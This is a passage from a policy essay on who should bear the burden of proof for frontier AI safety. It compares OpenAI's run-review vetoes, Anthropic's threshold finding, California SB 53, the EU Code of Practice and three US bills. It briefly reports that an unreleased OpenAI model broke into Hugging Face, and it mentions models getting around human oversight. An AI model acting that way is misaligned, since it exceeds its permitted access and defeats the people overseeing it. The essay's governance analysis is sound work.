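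Bu mentions no level of confidence that the procedure requires of reviewers, so the chief scientist might veto a run over a 5% doubt while the head of research accepts a 40% doubt. Having a veto also doesn't oblige reviewers to use it whenever they are unconvinced. A reviewer who finds the safety case unpersuasive but cannot point to a specific danger has to decide whether that is reason enough to stop an expensive run. OpenAI could settle the matter by telling reviewers to veto a run unless the safety case has persuaded them, and by specifying how confident they must be.

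### Anthropic acts on an expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

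A rule based on expectation can apply sooner than one based on observation. Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that AI has already doubled its rate of progress and an 80% chance that it will within a year. A rule that covers expected speed-ups would require the company to act now, while a rule that applies only once the company observes a doubling would let it carry on as before.

A "cannot rule out" rule would be stricter still, since the company would have to act on the 30% chance. In the private version of its August assessment, Anthropic had called it plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold. Under this rule, that judgment might have triggered the threshold three months earlier.

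Acting on an expectation gives a company time to build safeguards before it needs them. It also lets the company avoid the disputed question of what its current models are doing. METR's reviewers had thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, and Anthropic took no position on that in its finding.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must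 report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

A developer that does all this can release its model without having to convince anyone that it is safe. If California's attorney general thinks a company has broken its own framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state has to prove it in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The ban on false statements is also hard to enforce against vague ones, because the state would struggle to prove that a risk described as "very low" was actually higher.

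The law's defenders can say it was meant to produce evidence, not to decide which models are safe. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that this evidence will help lawmakers who would otherwise choose between acting too early and acting too late. California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and report that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

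The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more of the burden on developers. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it explains come from the EU's AI Act, so a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. Signatories with the most capable models must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They may proceed with development or release only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

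This comes close to requiring a safety case. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards, though it doesn't set a confidence level. As at Oyster Creek, a large enough margin can make up for a modest standard of proof. But the company proposes both the margin and the acceptable level of risk, so much depends on how hard the AI Office questions them. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, a much stronger threat than California's.

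In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released, and to models it uses internally only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Decisions about when to train and test unreleased models therefore depend heavily on OpenAI's own procedures.

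### Three American proposals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

A government with the power to block dangerous models normally bears the burden of proof, because it has to find a danger before it can act. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act seems closest to this approach. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have no fixed test to pass.

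Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. While the regulator was undecided, the model would stay unreleased, so uncertainty would count against the developer. But the regulator could weaken this rule by approving every model in which it found no specific danger. To prevent that, the law would have to specify what the developer must show and how convincingly.

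The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would reduce the government's main disadvantage, that developers have most of the evidence. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts would rule on harm that had already happened, so they would not need to forecast a disaster. But a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its total value, and compensation is useless if nobody survives to receive it. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

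### Can a developer prove a negative?

A safety case does not have to establish that harm is impossible. Developers can object that nobody can prove a model will never cause a catastrophe, and a law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban on new models. Buhl and colleagues treat "the system is safe enough" as equivalent to "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", and engineers in other industries regularly argue for limited claims of this kind.

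The objection has more force when the acceptable risk is tiny. No feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a yearly risk as low as 1 in 100 million, so a developer that had to rely on tests would always fail to prove its case. The problem comes from combining a very low threshold with weak evidence. A regulator could respond by accepting a higher threshold or by letting the developer make a narrower claim. OpenAI's plan for Astra shows how a narrower claim might work, since it is easier to argue that a small group of testers will use powerful cyber tools responsibly than that everyone will. If the developer can't support even the narrow claim, the burden of proof has served its purpose by showing that nobody can yet justify the release.

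### Would a strict burden help careless rivals?

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

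A careful company can make the world less safe by pausing, but only if the pause raises the risk from its rivals by more than it lowers its own. Suppose the company's next model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's model a 3% risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 4%, and a pause would cut it to 3% if the rival's risk stayed the same. To make the world less safe, the pause would have to raise the rival's risk by more than about one percentage point. That might happen if the careful company would otherwise have developed safety methods that the rival would copy, or defences against the rival's model. A company that relies on this argument should therefore say how its own work makes its rivals safer, and by roughly how much.

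The argument is also much weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise, because a law covers rivals within its reach too. OpenAI has called for shared rules for this reason. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, and a way to make national and international standards fit together. In November, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

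That proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that it specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Reviewers could use a perplexity score to decide when to look more closely at a model, but not to judge whether its safeguards work. Requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards, rather than disclose them, is a real change, so Downes's (2026) commentary is too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But until somebody defines the test, each company could decide for itself that it had passed.

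### Developers as judges in their own case

A company that judges its own safety case has a strong interest in approving it. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The September guidelines add vetoes, but company leaders hold these too.

The guidelines would hold the people responsible for a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it may also give them a reason to prefer a case that looks complete over one that admits serious doubts.

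Internal dissent works only if employees feel free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI told the Associated Press that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Whichever account is right, someone asked to write a dissent against a major training run may now worry about the consequences.

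Companies' claim that nobody else understands their models well enough to judge them is a good reason for developers to write the safety case, but not for them to decide whether it succeeds. The Nimrod's safety case went to a project team that wanted the aircraft to keep flying, whereas Cullen had a separate regulator judge the safety cases for oil platforms. OpenAI's guidelines partly provide for independent judgment by giving auditors enough access to check the safety case. METR's reviews have shown that outsiders can find serious flaws in a developer's reasoning, but METR cannot stop a release. A regulator with that power could also require companies to hand over their staff's written dissents, so that it would know where staff had found the argument weakest.
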